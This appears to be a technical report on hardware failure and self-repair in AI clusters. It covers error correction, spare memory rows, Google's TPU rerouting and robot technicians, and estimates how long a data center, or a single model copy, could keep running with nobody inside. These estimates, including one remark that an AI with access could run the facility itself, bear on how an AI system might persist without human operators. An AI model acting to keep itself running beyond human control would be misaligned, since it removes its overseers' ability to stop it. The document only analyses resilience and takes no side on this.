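A satellite is even harder to reach than the seabed, so its designers have to plan for hardware that nobody will repair. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 on board. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 for Project Suncatcher, which would link satellites carrying Google's TPUs into clusters.

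Radiation slowly damages chips in space. Google expects a shielded TPU to receive about 750 rads in five years. When Google exposed TPUs to a proton beam, the high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part and began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, 2.7 times the expected dose. No chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rads.

This suggests the chips could survive five years of slow radiation damage. But a beam test is quick, so it doesn't show whether solder joints, pumps or power supplies would last that long. Radiation also flips bits more often in orbit than on the ground, which would cause more crashes and silent errors even in undamaged chips.

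If GPUs failed in orbit at 1% a year, a satellite would lose about 5% of them in five years, and its designers could compensate by launching 5% more GPUs. The larger risk is a fault in the satellite's power, cooling or steering, because every chip on board depends on them. Spreading the GPUs across many small satellites limits how much computing capacity one such fault can remove.

A satellite constellation is only partly a fail-in-place system. Each satellite runs without repairs until it fails or reaches the end of its planned life, but the operator then has to launch another to keep total capacity steady. Replacements require chip factories, rockets and launch crews, so the work that technicians would have done on site moves to the people on the ground who build and launch new satellites.

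## Hardware that repairs or reroutes itself

When a machine breaks, software can leave it in place and move its work elsewhere. The hardware can handle many smaller faults by itself. People call this "self-healing", a term that covers four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Example | What happens to the damaged part | Used in AI clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Memory restores a flipped bit | It stays in use | Yes |
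| Built-in spares | A GPU replaces a bad row of memory with a spare one | The chip stops using it | Yes |
| Rerouting | Optical switches connect a healthy rack in place of a faulty one | It sits idle until someone repairs it | Yes |
| Material healing | Heat removes the damage from a worn memory cell | It works again | No |

### Correcting flipped bits

An error-correcting code stores a few extra bits with the data so that the memory can identify which bit has changed. To store the four bits 1011, for example, a Hamming code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit block. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, each set to make the number of ones in its group of positions even. The stored block is 0110011.

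| Check | Positions in the group | Bits as stored | Bits after bit 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 (even) | 0, 1, 0, 1 (even) |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 (even) | 1, 1, 0, 1 (odd) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 (even) | 0, 0, 0, 1 (odd) |

Checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6 is the position of the error, so the memory flips bit 6 back.

If bits 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, which wrongly points to bit 5. Flipping bit 5 would add a third error. An eighth bit prevents this by making the total number of ones even. One flip makes the total odd, but two flips leave it even while other checks fail, so the memory reports an uncorrectable error. Larger blocks need proportionally fewer extra bits, and a common version protects 64 bits with 8.

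An error-correcting code corrects the data but doesn't repair the memory cell. If the code can correct only one error per block, a cell stuck at one value can make a random flip elsewhere in the block uncorrectable. Crusoe's *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping*, a cloud company's guide for customers, therefore recommends monitoring correctable errors as an early warning.

### Spare rows in GPU memory

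Since the A100, Nvidia's data-center GPUs have had spare rows in every bank (section) of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). After an uncorrectable error, the GPU schedules a spare to replace the bad row. The replacement takes effect when the GPU resets and lasts for the rest of the GPU's life, according to Nvidia's *Row Remapping*. Programs can still use the full amount of memory. Older GPUs could only stop using the damaged area, at most 64 times.

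The supply of spare rows is limited. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which sets out when customers can return a GPU, lists three ways for a replacement to fail:

- The bank has already replaced eight rows because of uncorrectable errors.
- The row with the error is one that the GPU had already replaced.
- The GPU has already made 512 such replacements in total.

Cui and colleagues measured an error rate on H100s of about one uncorrectable error per GPU every ten years. At that rate, 512 spare rows would last an average GPU more than 5,000 years. But most errors occur on a small number of GPUs, often in neighboring rows, so one bank can use up its spares while the others still have many left. This may be why row replacement failed after a third of the H100 errors, even though those GPUs were in their first months of service.

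When a bank has no spare rows left, the GPU can take back one it used for a correctable error and use it for an uncorrectable one. The 254 replacements on Lablup's failing GPU were all for correctable errors, so they didn't mean that it had used up half of its limit.

Some of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can also replace larger parts of their memory. According to Nvidia's *RAS Repair*, if a memory bank has already had two rows replaced and has another uncorrectable error, the GPU tries to swap in a spare memory channel, which serves many banks. It can also replace a faulty slice of its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Both repairs take effect after a reboot, which software can trigger remotely.

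On the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Nvidia's diagnostic software can permanently disconnect a faulty channel by programming tiny fuses in the chip. Nvidia warned that GPUs repaired this way could fail a security check under older drivers, because their hardware no longer matched the expected measurements. An unattended facility that relied on this check could lose the use of a working GPU until it installed a newer driver.

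Ordinary server memory can also replace faulty areas with spares. For applications that can't tolerate any memory failure, Cisco recommends mirroring, which stores everything twice and so halves the usable memory.

### Spare lanes and lasers

An HBM stack exchanges data with the processor over more than a thousand tiny connections, and the HBM standard provides spares for some of them. Links between chips in the same package can have spares too. The densest version of UCIe, an industry standard for such links, has four spare lanes for every 64. If lane 10 breaks, its signal moves to lane 11, lane 11's moves to lane 12, and so on until the last signal uses a spare. A cheaper version has no spare lanes, so a link with a broken lane drops to half its width.

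Spares are especially useful in co-packaged optics, where a technician can't unplug a failed part. Kohli and Teissier calculate the effect of spares for arrays that send data over many lanes, each with its own laser or tiny LED. They measure failures in FIT, the number expected in a billion hours of operation. The last column shows their results as annual failures in a cluster with 100,000 arrays.

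| Array | FIT without spares | FIT with spares | Failures a year in 100,000 arrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 slow laser lanes | about 100 | about 10, with 10% spares | falls from 88 to 9 |
| 1,600 LEDs | 160 | under 10, with 15% spares | falls from 140 to under 9 |
| 32 fast laser lanes | 6.4 | about 1, with two spares | falls from 6 to 1 |

The laser figures are based on the failure rate of lasers made by Coherent, with an allowance for the other parts of each lane.

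If lanes failed independently, spares would help far more than this. An array with a rate of 100 FIT has a 0.44% chance of losing a lane in five years. With one spare, the array would fail only if it lost two lanes, and the chance of that is about

0.0044² / 2 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Ten percent spares would provide 51 extra lanes and make such a failure practically impossible. The remaining 10 FIT would have to come from faults that disable many lanes at once, unless the estimate is very cautious.

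A spare laser doesn't help if it depends on the same faulty circuit board as the laser it replaces, and Google's experience suggests that lasers aren't always the main cause of failures in optics. Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* quotes Google's Ryohei Urata as saying that the company had eliminated laser failures in the optics for its sixth-generation TPUs. The remaining failures had dozens of smaller causes, including firmware, circuit boards and the fine wires that connect chips to their packages.

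Spares can also work with error correction. Kohli and Teissier describe a Microsoft link that carries check data on some of its LED channels. If a channel fails, the link uses the check data to reconstruct the missing data while a spare takes over, so the link doesn't drop.

### Spare cores

A processor core is a unit that can run its own instructions. Nvidia's Vera CPU has 91 cores but uses only 88, according to Chu and colleagues. The other three let Nvidia sell chips that come out of the factory with a few bad cores.

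Cerebras relies much more heavily on spare cores. Most manufacturers cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips and discard the bad ones, but Cerebras turns almost the whole wafer into one processor, which is certain to contain defects. Its WSE-3 has about 970,000 cores and uses 900,000 of them. Each core measures only about 0.05 square millimeters, so a defect wastes very little silicon. Extra connections bypass the bad cores, so programs can use the working ones as a regular grid.

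These spares mainly make up for manufacturing defects. A spare core can replace one that wears out later only if the manufacturer lets software turn it on. There is little public information about how often cores fail in service.

### Google's optical circuit switches

Google's TPU machines use rerouting on a much larger scale. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah et al., 2024) describes how it works in the TPU v4, a machine with 4,096 TPUs in 64 racks. Fixed electrical wiring connects the 64 TPUs in each rack as a 4×4×4 cube. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links to a set of 48 optical circuit switches.

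Tiny mirrors inside each switch steer light from one fiber to another and can change position within milliseconds. Links in the same position on every cube connect to the same switch, so the switches can join any group of cubes, even if their racks are far apart.

When a job starts, software chooses healthy cubes, sets the mirrors and runs a short test on each server. If a server later fails, the software stops the job, replaces the server's whole cube with a healthy one and restarts the job from the last checkpoint. It then diagnoses the faulty server and calls in a technician if necessary.

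Suppose each server is available 99% of the time. A job that needs all 1,024 servers of a machine with fixed wiring would find them all working only 0.003% of the time. A cube has 16 servers, so the chance that all of them work is

0.99^16 = 0.85.

On average, 54 of the 64 cubes would be ready for use, and the switches could combine them for a large job.

The next table uses the average daily failure rates that Google measured, on the assumption that the optical links fail at the same rate as network cables.

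| Part | Number in the machine | Share failing each day | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with four TPUs | 1,024 | 0.08% | 0.8 a day |
| Optical links | 6,144 | 0.005% | 0.3 a day |
| Optical switches | 48 | 0.04% | 1 every 52 days |

The server rate equals about 7 failures per 100 TPUs per year. That is lower than most published interruption rates for GPU clusters, but Google may count failures differently.

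Switches rarely fail, but a failure affects every cube because each cube loses its links to that switch. The TPUs can then route data around the missing links through their neighbors. In tests on nine Google workloads, rerouting made each training step 0.5 to 8.6% slower. Google prioritizes repairing failed switches, and usually fewer than 2% of jobs need rerouting at any time.

Zu and colleagues report 99.98% availability with these methods. The figure measures how reliably the system could provide machines for jobs while technicians continued to repair hardware. Jobs could still be interrupted, and hardware outages affected about 1% of them.

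### What later TPUs changed

Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU, comes in machines of 9,216 chips, or 144 cubes. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* explains that this is enough for four jobs of 32 cubes each, with 16 cubes to spare.

Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, give Google's availability figures for Ironwood. At least 130 cubes should be fully working and connected for 95% of each month, and at least 125 for 99%. Their model treats cubes as independent, each with the same chance p of being available. The probability that at least k of 144 cubes are available is the sum of

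C(144, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(144 − i)

for every i from k to 144, where C(144, i) is the number of ways to choose i cubes. A p of about 93.5% gives the 95% figure for 130 cubes. At that p, an average of nine cubes are out of action at any time, even with technicians on site. The same p would allow Google to promise 127 cubes for 99% of the month, two more than it does. Google may have added a safety margin, or faults may hit several cubes together more often than the model assumes.

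Ironwood also checks itself for silent data corruption. Its main calculating unit runs built-in tests in the factory and in service. Another circuit randomly repeats some calculations on different hardware during idle moments and compares the results. Google reports that this checking doesn't slow the chip down and that it has found defective units that every other test missed. The optical switches disconnect those units right away, and Google repairs them later.

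TPU v4 fixed its routes when a job started. The TPU 8t, announced in 2026, can route around a faulty link between chips without stopping the job, according to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. A dead chip still forces the job to restart from a checkpoint on a spare node, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

Google aims for the 8t to spend more than 97% of its time on useful training. It previously reported 97% for its first Gemini model on TPU v4, and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several larger TPU v5p machines at once.

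If Ironwood's 2,304 servers failed at the TPU v4 rate, a machine would have 1.8 server failures a day. Without technicians, its 16 spare cubes would last about nine days if no server recovered, or one to three months if only 10 to 30% of the failures were permanent. Each lost cube would still contain about 60 working TPUs, which smaller jobs could use. But the wiring inside a cube is fixed, so only a person could repair one damaged cube with a working server from another.

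### Nvidia's Rubin racks

Nvidia says the GPUs in its 2026 Rubin system can test themselves while working and repair their fast on-chip memory without going offline. It also says that if one of a rack's nine switch trays stops working, the rack should send data through the other eight and keep its jobs running. That would reduce the rack's switching capacity by about 11%.

Nvidia promises "zero planned downtime at rack scale" and says technicians can replace compute trays without interrupting active work, but it also says a compute tray has to go offline for maintenance. A tray can go offline without interrupting the work if the job first moves to spare GPUs in other trays, but a person still has to replace the tray.

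Chu and colleagues report that cables were the main point of failure when manufacturers assembled the previous generation of racks, so Nvidia removed them from Rubin's compute trays.

Rubin is too new for there to be much field data on how often its racks fail. In July 2026, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) described a Rubin rack running OpenAI workloads in Nvidia's laboratory. Rubin has been in service for far less time than Titan's GPUs had been when their hidden defect appeared.

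### Materials and circuits that recover from damage

A few laboratory experiments have reversed physical damage. In 2012, engineers at the memory maker Macronix built flash memory with tiny heaters beside the cells. Flash wears out because each write slightly damages a thin insulating layer. Heating the cells to more than 800°C for a few thousandths of a second repaired that layer, and the cells survived more than 100 million writes, compared with about 10,000 for ordinary flash.

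Researchers at the University of Illinois repaired a broken circuit with liquid metal. They placed capsules of a gallium-indium alloy on top of a metal line. When the line cracked, the capsules broke too, and the metal flowed into the gap. Nearly all of the line's conductivity returned in less than a millisecond.

Aged transistors can also partly recover, because some of the electric charge trapped in them escapes when the voltage is off. Guo, Burleson and Stan sped up this recovery in 2014 by heating worn chips and applying a slightly negative voltage. The chips regained most of their lost speed margin in a quarter of the time it took to age them.

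In 2013, a team at Caltech built amplifier chips that could recover after a laser destroyed some of their transistors. Sensors measured the chip's output, and a controller adjusted the surviving transistors until the amplifier worked well again. This was closer to rerouting than to repair, because the destroyed transistors still didn't work.

No commercial AI GPU is known to use any of these techniques. The liquid-metal capsules are hundreds of times as wide as a GPU's thinnest wires, so they might work in circuit boards but not inside a chip. Heaters would take up space among billions of transistors, and temperatures of 800°C could damage nearby wiring. Reversing transistor aging is probably the closest to practical use because it needs no new materials, but it can't repair a cracked solder joint or a wire cut by electromigration.

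### Parts without a built-in spare

Error correction, spare parts and rerouting all have limits. A stuck bit can use up the one correction available in its block, a memory bank has a fixed number of spare rows, and an Ironwood machine has only a few spare cubes. Software can delay the point at which these run out by running the hardware cooler or giving up some capacity.

Spare memory rows and cores inside a chip can't make up for failures outside it. A GPU with hundreds of unused rows still can't run if its power supply fails or its coolant stops flowing. Spares also can't repair a failed GPU board, the main cause of IBM's server crashes.

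Rerouting can move work away from a failed board, but it doesn't repair the board. It also can't help when a failed pump stops the cooling for every rack that could have taken over the work.

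## How long a facility could run with no one inside

When nobody can replace a failed board or pump, a facility's computing capacity can only fall. Its unattended running time is how long it can deliver a stated share of its normal staffed output with nobody entering. That time depends heavily on the share chosen. A company that sells AI services might need 90%, while running one copy of a model on eight GPUs takes less than 0.01% of a 100,000-GPU cluster. Even with staff, output is below the maximum. *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Reflection's pretraining run for Beam spent only 77% of its time on useful steps.

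The time also depends on what continues outside the building. There are three cases:

- Operators keep working remotely, and the facility still gets power, water and a network connection.
- All human action stops, but power, water and the network continue. This is artificial, because people run the grid, but it separates the loss of operators from the loss of power.
- Power and deliveries stop too.

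No operator is known to have tested how long a large AI cluster would last with no one inside. The estimates below are original calculations based on published failure rates and assumptions. They are for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, without robots.

### Losing GPUs

If GPUs fail at a constant rate and nobody replaces them, the number still in use after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−krt)

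N₀ is the number at the start, r is the annual rate of permanent failure per GPU, and k is the number of GPUs that go out of use with each failed one. Half of the capacity is gone when

t = 0.693 / (kr).

The highest estimate of r is 9.1%, which counts every Llama 3 interruption from a faulty GPU or its memory as a dead GPU. At that rate, half of the capacity lasts

k = 1 (one GPU): 0.693 / 0.091 = 7.6 years
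k = 8 (a server): 0.693 / (8 × 0.091) = 0.95 years, or 11 months
k = 72 (a rack): 0.693 / (72 × 0.091) = 0.106 years, or 39 days.

The next table repeats the calculation with other rates. IBM's figures, from *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, count server crashes, so they don't include a rate for the loss of a single GPU.

| Source of the failure rate | Failures per 100 GPUs per year | Half-life if one GPU is lost | If a server is lost | If a rack is lost |
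|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, first two years | 0.28 | 248 years | 31 years | 3.5 years |
| Middle estimate for newer GPUs | 1 | 69 years | 8.7 years | 12 months |
| IBM, average month | 3 | – | 2.9 years | 4 months |
| IBM, worst month | 7.5 | – | 14 months | 47 days |
| Llama 3, upper limit | 9.1 | 7.6 years | 11 months | 39 days |

The size of the group, k, matters even more than the failure rate, because k varies by a factor of 72 while the rates in the table vary by a factor of 33. k depends largely on software.

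Both ends of the range in the Llama 3 row are probably too pessimistic. *Leto* cites two studies, in which jobs could resume on the same hardware after 22.7% and 73% of failures, respectively. If the same shares applied to Llama 3's GPU and memory failures, r would be between 2.5% and 7%. A cluster that lost a whole server to each remaining failure would then keep half of its capacity for between 15 months and 3.5 years. Even those rates are too high, because a reset clears many of the remaining faults.

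One dead GPU is also unlikely to disable a whole rack. Reflection used 16 of the 18 trays in each rack, so a rack could still supply 64 GPUs after two trays had failed. If each GPU failure disables one four-GPU tray, half of the racks could still supply 64 GPUs after about five months at the 9.1% rate, or after nearly four years at 1%.

### Where wear-out breaks the formula

The 248-year result is absurd because the formula assumes that an old GPU is no more likely to fail than a new one. Figures from Zimmer and colleagues imply that Titan's annual failure rate later reached 23%.

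If the annual failure rate per GPU (r) stayed at 0.28% for two and a half years and then jumped to 23%, half of the GPUs would be lost after 5.4 years with each failure removing one GPU, or after 2.8 years with each removing eight. The second figure applies Titan's failure rate to a modern server with eight GPUs, although Titan had only one GPU per server.

There is too little data on newer GPUs to predict when they will start to wear out, although the second-hand V100s suggest that some models last much longer than Titan's. Any estimate above about three years therefore depends on GPUs aging better than can be established from the available records.

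### Adding the network

A working GPU is of little use to a large job if its link or switch has failed. Alibaba's monthly rates, which Borrill reproduces, come to 0.68% a year for links and 0.61% for switches. If one bad link takes a whole server out of use, and all eight of its links go to the same switch, the annual loss rate per server is

8 × (r + 0.68%) + 0.61%.

If the annual failure rate, r, is 1%, including network failures raises the annual loss rate to 14% and cuts the half-life from 8.7 years to 4.9. If r is 9.1%, the half-life falls only from 11.4 months to 10.6. At Titan's early failure rate, network failures would cause almost three quarters of the losses.

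These figures are cautious for the network, because a reboot can restore some switches and links, and many clusters connect each server to several switches. The five-year link life in the estimate that *MCCL* cites would mean a much higher failure rate, 20% a year. With r at 1%, half of the servers would then be lost in five months. Alibaba's lower rate is the better guide because it comes from production clusters, while the five-year life is an illustration of scale.

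### Losing the whole building

GPU and link failures reduce capacity gradually, but a cooling or power failure can stop all computing at once. There are no good data on how often such a stoppage happens without maintenance, so estimating how long a facility could run requires a simple model.

Suppose a hall depends on ten kinds of equipment, such as pumps, chillers and UPS units. It has two units of each kind, and one is enough. Each unit has a 10% chance per year of a failure that only someone on site could repair. If the units fail independently, the chance that the hall is still running after t years is

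(1 − (1 − 0.9^t)²)^10.

This gives the hall a 90% chance of lasting one year, 69% for two years, 47% for three and 16% for five. It has an even chance of lasting 2.8 years.

The next table adds common-cause failures, which disable both units of a kind together. β is their share of each unit's failure rate.

| β | Chance of a stoppage within a month | Within a year | Time with an even chance of a stoppage |
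|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 10% | 2.8 years |
| 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 0.9% | 17% | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 4.3% | 42% | 1.2 years |

If a small share of failures have a common cause, a stoppage in the first month becomes about ten times as likely, but the result over several years barely changes because the hall has probably used up some of its backups by then. The failure rate of each unit matters more. With no common-cause failures, a rate of 5% a year would roughly double the running time from 2.8 years to 5.8, and a rate of 20% would roughly halve it to 1.3.

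The 10% rate is an assumption, but the results are not obviously too pessimistic. In the Uptime Institute's survey, 47% of operators had a noticeable outage within three years, even with staff. However, many operators run several sites, and most outages end within hours or days. If even one of the power events that stopped Reflection's whole fleet needed on-site repairs, Reflection's rate of such stoppages was probably much higher than the model's rate for the first year.

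The table below compares the causes of loss. For the building, the percentage is the chance of losing everything, with β at 5%.

| Cause | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| GPU failures at 1% a year, one GPU lost each time | 1% | 3% |
| GPU failures at 1% a year, whole server lost | 8% | 21% |
| GPU failures at 9.1% a year, whole server lost | 52% | 89% |
| Links and switches, whole server lost | 6% | 17% |
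| Power or cooling stops the building | 13% | 57% |

At the middle estimate for GPU failures, the building is the largest risk, and software that handles dead GPUs better would increase its share of the total. GPU failures are the largest risk only if their rate is close to the Llama 3 upper limit and each one disables a whole server.

The model leaves out the effects of missed maintenance, which could stop a hall sooner. If a coolant filter clogs after four months, the racks downstream can overheat even though every pump still works. Remote operators could postpone this by reducing the load. A hall with dry coolers and oversized filters would run longer, but most halls have technicians, so designers have little reason to plan for years without them.

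Microsoft's underwater data center, which ran for two years without repairs, is the closest thing to a real test of running a facility with no one inside. But the sea cooled it, so it provides little evidence of how long the filters and chillers in a large AI hall would last without maintenance.

### Spare servers and repair times

A synchronous training job can stop long before half of the servers have failed, because it usually needs a fixed number of them. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes a simulator that follows servers through failure, repair and return to service. In its example of a job on 4,096 servers, failed servers first go through two hours of automated repair, and some then go to a technician for repairs that take two days.

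In these simulations, a few extra servers were enough. Pattabiraman and colleagues recommend no more than 32, although they also give a total of 4,160 servers, which would be 64 extra. Increasing the technicians' repair time from one day to three had little effect on the length of the job, which depended much more on the time needed to restart after each failure.

A short calculation explains why so few spares were enough. The average number of servers under repair equals the number of failures per day times the average repair time. With the default settings, there are about 66 failures a day. If one failed server in five goes to a technician, as the settings seem to mean, the average repair time is 2 + 0.2 × 48 = 11.6 hours, and the number under repair is

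66 × 11.6 / 24 = 32.

The figure of 480 spares for a million GPUs from Epoch AI rests on the same reasoning.

Without technicians, failed servers are never repaired, so any fixed number of spares eventually runs out. In the example, the cluster would lose 13 servers a day. Even with 64 extra servers and the simulator's reserve of 200, the job would run short of servers after 20 days. The example's failure rate is about four times Llama 3's, although the paper describes the two as consistent. At Llama 3's rate, the spares would last about 12 weeks. Pattabiraman and colleagues call their settings hypothetical and did not simulate a cluster without repairs, so their results support the calculation only for a cluster with staff.

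At the interruption rate seen in Llama 3's training, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted 47 times a day. If 10 to 30% of those interruptions permanently disabled a server, the job would lose 5 to 14 servers a day. A 0.4% reserve of spare servers, as in Epoch AI's example, would last four to eleven days, and IBM's 10% reserve would last three to nine months.

The job could then continue at a smaller size with software like that tested by Salpekar and colleagues at Meta, so training capacity would decline roughly as serving capacity does.

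### Keeping a single copy running

When a facility serves users, each copy of the model can run without the others, so capacity follows the decay formula. Keeping just one copy running is much easier, because it may need only one server. The two models in the *FailSafe* tests normally use a single eight-GPU server. Larger models can also fit on one. Beam's 501 billion parameters take up 501 gigabytes at one byte each, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory.

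If M servers each fail at an annual rate q, the average time until the last one fails is about

(ln M + 0.58) / q.

With 12,500 servers and the highest loss rate, 79% a year including the network, that is

(9.43 + 0.58) / 0.79 = 12.7 years.

Wear-out would shorten the time a facility could run unattended, but the last server would still run for nearly eight years on average if GPU failures followed the Titan pattern, with a jump to 23% after two and a half years. Software could spare some servers much of the wear by leaving them off at first.

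A single copy therefore won't run out of GPUs for many years, but it still needs very small amounts of power and cooling. The 100 tonnes of water that can absorb a 10-megawatt hall's heat for about ten minutes could absorb one 10-kilowatt server's heat for a week. By then the pipes and walls would probably be losing heat as fast as the server produced it. The pumps would still have to work, unless the server was air-cooled.

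Having several buildings also improves the odds that part of the facility keeps running. If each of eight buildings has a 16% chance of running after five years, there is a 75% chance that at least one still is, provided they fail independently. Buildings on one campus often share a substation, a design and weather, so the true chance is lower.

### Losing the operators

A large cluster can run with few remote operators. Reflection had two people on call at any time during its long runs, and software handled most failures. But the failures that software doesn't handle become a problem if nobody responds to them.

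Meta's Llama 3 training run needed manual intervention three times, an average of once every 18 days. At that rate, a large training job would have a 19% chance of running for 30 days without a failure that needed an operator. In about four weeks of Reflection's reinforcement learning run, automatic recovery failed twice and people had to restore service. Another seven automatic recovery attempts were interrupted before they finished.

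Some of these problems would end the job but not damage the hardware. Reflection's login credentials expired during a run and crashed it, and its shared storage slowed down or became unreachable several times until outside partners fixed it. Changes to the network outside the cluster caused two of the storage incidents. If all human action stopped, those changes would stop too, but credentials, licenses and security certificates would keep expiring.

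Serving would be disrupted less at first, because a fault that software can't clear may affect only one copy of the model. Reflection's staff sometimes had to stop a copy that kept crashing or mark a bad server as unhealthy. Without staff, such faults would accumulate, and one expired certificate could cut off every copy on the same day.

An AI system with the right access could do much of this work. The facility would then decline at the same rate as one with remote operators, as long as the AI kept running.

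### Losing the power

If grid power stops and the generators or transfer switches fail, all computing ends within minutes. If they work, the facility can run until its fuel runs out. Many data centers store enough diesel for one to three days at full load, and halving the load would roughly double that time.

One model copy could run for much longer. Suppose a hall has five large generators, each with two days of fuel at full load. A large diesel engine might burn a tenth of its full-load fuel even when it powers almost nothing. At that rate, each generator could run for 20 days, and the five could run one at a time for a total of 100 days. Each engine would probably be due for an oil change after its 20 days.

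A site with its own gas turbines, like SpaceXAI's in Memphis, depends on a pipeline instead of fuel trucks. Solar panels with batteries could power a small job without deliveries until the batteries or the electronics wore out.

### The range of estimates

The table brings the calculations together. The ranges cover plausible assumptions for an ordinary AI facility and are not statistical confidence intervals.

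| What continues | Work | Unattended running time | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operators and power | Full-size training job | 4 days to 9 months | Number of spare servers |
| Remote operators and power | Half of serving capacity | 3 months to 3 years | How long cooling lasts without maintenance |
| Remote operators and power | One model copy | 2 to 10 years | Whether any part of the site keeps power and cooling |
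| Power only | Full-size training job | 2 days to 6 weeks | Time until a failure needs an operator |
| Power only | Half of serving capacity | Weeks to 2 years | Expiring credentials and faults that software can't clear |
| Power only | One model copy | Months to several years | Whether software can restart it on another server |
| Neither | Full-size training job | Minutes to 3 days | Whether the generators start, and stored fuel |
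| Neither | Half of serving capacity | Minutes to 6 days | Stored fuel |
| Neither | One model copy | Minutes to 3 months | Fuel use at very low load |

A reasonable guess is that a modern liquid-cooled facility with remote operators would keep half of its serving capacity for about a year. The building's power and cooling account for more of the uncertainty than the GPUs do. An operator could reduce that uncertainty by keeping everyone out of one hall for six months while remote staff recorded what failed.

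## Robots as replacements for technicians

All of these running times are for a building without robots. A robot that could clean fibers, swap trays and change filters would lengthen these times without anyone going inside. Microsoft, Meta and several startups are working on such machines, but the robots in regular use at data centers mostly move, count or watch things.

### Microsoft's self-maintaining systems

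In 2024, Hong and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed "self-maintaining systems", in which the software that detects a fault also sends a robot to fix it. They think this could cut repair times to minutes. They also adapted the car industry's self-driving scale for data centers.

| Level | What the machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All repairs |
| 1 | Help with parts of a repair | Operate the machines |
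| 2 | Specialized tasks | Supervise, or control the robots remotely |
| 3 | Whole repairs from start to finish | Supervise a little |
| 4 | Every repair in the data center | Oversee the site without entering the halls |

Microsoft was mainly working on levels 1 and 2. Hong and colleagues expected levels 3 and 4 to be easier once robots had reached level 2. That seems optimistic, because at level 2 people still handle unusual cases, which a level 4 robot would have to handle alone.

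The team built two main robots. One has a thin gripper that slides between the cables, gently parts them and pulls out a transceiver by its tab, without pressing on the fiber. The other takes the transceiver, detaches the fiber, photographs both ends, cleans them, checks them again and reassembles the parts. It inspects eight fibers in less than 30 seconds, faster than a trained technician, and the whole job takes a few minutes. If a part still fails inspection, the robot calls for a person. The paper's abstract also lists replacing fiber cables, but according to the main text, the team was not working on laying new ones.

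One argument for robots is that they could cause fewer secondary faults than technicians, who often disturb neighboring cables. A narrow gripper touches fewer cables, and the robot's software can predict which ones the robot will touch, so the network can move traffic off those links before the repair starts. Because each repair would carry less risk, robots could also do preventive work, such as reseating every transceiver on a switch where several have already failed.

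Hong and colleagues give no measurements of how often robots or technicians cause secondary faults. The effect on the number of repairs may be modest. If a share c of all repairs causes a new fault, and every new fault needs a repair with the same risk, 1,000 original faults lead to

1,000 / (1 − c) repairs.

Fixing 1,000 faults takes about 1,111 repairs if one repair in ten causes a new fault that must also be fixed, and about 1,020 if one in fifty does. A robot that reduced the rate from one in ten to one in fifty would save only 8% of the repairs, although it would also disrupt fewer jobs running on neighboring links.

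### Prototypes since 2024

*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, describes how a robot can reach a transceiver through the tangled cables of a switch, which may hold up to 96 transceivers. The robot photographs the area from more than 50 positions and builds a 3D model of the cables in a few minutes, or a rougher model from about six photographs in seconds. The software then plans a path that pushes some cables aside. It counts the plan as a success if the gripper ends up within a millimeter of its target with only the right cable above it.

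The paper reports high success rates in moderate clutter, with a single row of cables and some free space between them. Real switches can be much denser, especially near the edges, where ties hold the cables in stiff bundles. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* sets a goal of robots that handle hardware from rack assembly to decommissioning, but still presents them as research.

The chip company Analog Devices has published more detailed results for a similar task. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to unplug a fiber connector, press its end against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. A person controlling the arm remotely demonstrated each step about 100 times. The best version, with one camera on the wrist and another facing the scene, scored 76%, compared with 36% for a version with only the wrist camera.

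The 76% counts successful grasps and successful insertions separately, so it is higher than the share of attempts in which the robot finished the job. The robot made 48 attempts and could score twice in each, and it succeeded 73 times out of a possible 96. The versions with good depth perception grasped the connector in 42 to 47 of their 48 attempts, so the best version must have reinserted it in 26 to 31, completing between 54% and 65% of its attempts.

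The test was also easier than real maintenance. All the other ports were empty, because the two-fingered gripper is too clumsy to work between tightly packed connectors. The cleaning step succeeded every time, but the software only checked that the connector had pressed hard enough on a 3D-printed pad, not that the fiber was clean. Small changes in the scene made the robot fail, including the removal of a red plastic block from the background.

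### Meta's trials

In August 2026 Wired described robot trials at Meta, based on interviews with current and former workers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes the main ones:

| Machine | Site | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025 | Swapping network cables |
| Robots from ABB | Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio | Reseating components |
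| An arm from Kinova | Not given | Switching servers off and on |

The ABB machine is an arm on a wheeled base with a lift, according to ServerNews' *Meta✴ внедряет роботов в ЦОД для замены людей* (2026). Watney was showing a laundry-folding robot in 2023 and turned to data centers only in early 2025. Meta also uses a much simpler device that presses the power button on a Mac Mini or similar computer.

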